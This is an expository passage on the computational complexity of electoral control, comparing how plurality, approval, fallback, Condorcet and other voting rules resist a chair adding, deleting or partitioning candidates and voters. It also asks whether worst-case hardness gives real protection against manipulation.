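Since no rule did best everywhere, researchers looked for one that resists as many types of control as possible. They usually counted 22 types, which cover adding, deleting and partitioning candidates or voters, each with a constructive and a destructive goal. *Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (2010) showed that fallback voting resists 19 of them. Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues (2011) raised the number to 20 in *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*, then the highest for any natural rule whose winners are easy to compute. The two exceptions are destructive control by adding voters and by deleting voters.

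They considered the search that began with Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick "essentially completed", partly because destructive control can seem less important than constructive control. Yet one of them, Jörg Rothe, had helped introduce destructive control, on the grounds that people often care most about keeping someone out.

The paper on fallback voting also counts vulnerabilities, with six for plurality, seven each for Copeland and Condorcet, and nine for approval. These totals are not fully comparable because Condorcet voting never produces a tie for first place. The variants that handle ties differently don't apply to it, so it has only 14 entries in the table by Hemaspaandra and colleagues. Seven of those are vulnerable, compared with six of 22 for plurality.

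Counting only resistances would also understate how well approval voting is protected, because it ignores immunity, which is better protection than resistance. Approval voting's 22 entries are nine vulnerabilities, nine immunities and four resistances. A high total may also come from types of control that a particular group doesn't care about. For deletion alone, for example, fallback voting has the same four labels as 3-approval.

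Some types are the same problem under different names. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton found seven pairs of types that have the same answer in every election under every voting rule. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, then looked for more such pairs. They worked with 44 types, because each of the 22 has one version where a tie counts as a win and one where it doesn't. Of the 946 possible pairs, 322 take the same kind of input and can be compared.

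They found no further pairs that coincide under every rule with ranked ballots. Approval voting adds 14 pairs that coincide under that rule, veto adds one and plurality adds none. Six of the seven general pairs come from four types that are all the same problem, and the seventh consists of two other types. The 44 names therefore describe at most 40 different problems, and a tally of resistances may count a single fact several times.

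The duplicates don't affect the deletion results for plurality, veto and approval voting. The seven general pairs all involve destructive control by partition. A deletion problem can coincide only with another deletion problem, since the other types take different inputs. Deletion has eight versions, depending on whether the chair deletes candidates or voters, wants p to win or d to lose, and treats a tie as a win.

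Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that no constructive type coincides with a destructive one under any rule. For deletion, they use an election with one candidate, one voter and a budget of 0, so the chair can't change anything. The answer is yes only for the constructive problem if the candidate wins, and only for the destructive problem if the rule elects nobody.

Three elections with two candidates show that the remaining versions also differ under plurality and veto, and under approval voting if each voter approves only the candidate she prefers:

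- Two candidates tie and the budget is 0. Either candidate wins if a tie counts as a win, and doesn't if it must be an outright win.
- Three voters all prefer x to p and the budget is 1. Deleting x makes p win, but deleting one voter doesn't.
- Two of three voters prefer d to x and the budget is 2. Deleting those two voters stops d, but deleting x doesn't.

The extra pairs for veto and approval voting must therefore involve other types of control.

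Under some other rules, deletion types do coincide. Chavrimootoo and colleagues identify ten pairs of types that coincide if and only if a rule never elects more than one candidate. Under Condorcet voting, for example, winning and winning alone mean the same thing, so each of its four deletion problems appears twice among the 44 types. The same paper reports 64 new coinciding pairs across seven rules, including Copeland and fallback voting.

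### Does "hard to compute" mean "safe"?

The label "resistant" is based on the idea that interference is a threat only if someone can work out how to do it. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, traces much of the research to the belief that complexity "serves as a robust barrier against strategic behavior". Yang acknowledges that experiments have weakened this belief by showing that many election problems that are hard in theory are often easy to solve on practical instances. Polyakovskiy and colleagues, for example, solved 627 real plurality elections, although few of them could have been difficult.

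NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but a chair only has to control one election, which may be an easy one. In their paper on fallback voting, Erdélyi and colleagues call worst-case hardness "at best an indication of security". They also proved that several of the problems are W[2]-hard in the number of deletions, which makes an FPT algorithm for small budgets very unlikely. W[2]-hardness is stronger evidence than NP-hardness, but it still concerns the worst case.

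A single classification can also cover instances of very different difficulty. Yang studied the successive procedure, which many European parliaments use to choose among motions. It considers the motions in a fixed order and selects the first one that a majority prefers to all the later ones. A chair can delete a candidate by keeping a motion off the agenda. Making a motion win this way is W[1]-hard in the number of deletions when that motion comes first in the order. The problem is FPT in the number of motions that come after it, so it may be easy when only a few do.

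A chair also doesn't always need the smallest possible deletion. Faliszewski and colleagues found good approximation algorithms for deleting weighted voters under t-approval and t-veto, so NP-completeness offers little protection there against a chair who can make some extra deletions. This objection to relying on NP-completeness is weaker for deleting candidates under plurality, where good approximations are unlikely for making p win and impossible for stopping d unless P = NP.

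Some interference needs no algorithm. Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention a teacher who hands out course evaluations on a day when some discontented students are absent. The teacher only has to know who those students are, and may find out by luck.

All the classifications also assume that the chair knows every ballot, which few real organisers do. The problems classified as hard remain hard without this assumption, since allowing for partial information can't make a problem easier in general. *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* therefore leaves out adding and deleting candidates, which are already hard for a fully informed chair.

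A chair who has to guess the votes may be less dangerous than the easy entries suggest. To delete voters under plurality, the chair needs to know only each voter's first choice, which party membership or a conversation might reveal. Deleting candidates also requires knowing whom voters would support next.

Yang responds to the experiments by saying that establishing a problem's theoretical complexity is "a foundational step" towards understanding it. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that computational difficulty prevents attacks in practice. Erdélyi and colleagues' 2021 paper makes a more practical argument, that someone designing a system in which software agents vote should first ask which attacks are likely, then compare how well the rules resist them.

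When comparing rules, the easy entries are more reliable than the hard ones. The proof that deleting voters is easy under plurality covers every election, so an organiser who uses plurality and whose voters' preferences are well known has good reason to make sure everyone can vote. The proof that deleting candidates is hard shows only that some elections are difficult, and the organiser's election may not be one of them.
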